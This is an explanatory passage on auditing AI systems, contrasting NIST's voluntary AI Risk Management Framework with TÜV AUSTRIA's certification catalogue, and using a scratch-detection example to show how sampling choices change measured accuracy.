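In the United States, the main general guidance is the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe, 2025) considers the framework's provisions on measuring risk a form of audit. Organisations that follow the framework document their test sets, metrics and tools, and show that a system is valid and reliable before they deploy it. They also involve assessors who didn't develop the system but may work for the same company. The framework is voluntary and sets no failure rate or margin of agreement.

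TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue is much more specific about statistics. The first version, described in *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021), didn't cover reinforcement learning or unsupervised learning, and assumed that the data would stay the same after deployment. By 2025 the catalogue also covered monitoring for changes in the data. To get a certificate, a developer must define exactly where the system will be used, set minimum performance requirements based on the risks, and pass statistical tests on independent samples that the development team hasn't seen.

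The developer also has to describe how to draw such a sample, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the test. Schweighofer and colleagues explain why, using the example of a system that looks for scratches on painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. Suppose the system judges 95% of the blue parts and 60% of the red ones correctly. An auditor who picks parts at random from production will measure 88% accuracy, while one who tests equal numbers of each colour will measure 77.5%. Both results are correct for the same system, but without the sampling instructions the second would seem to refute the first.
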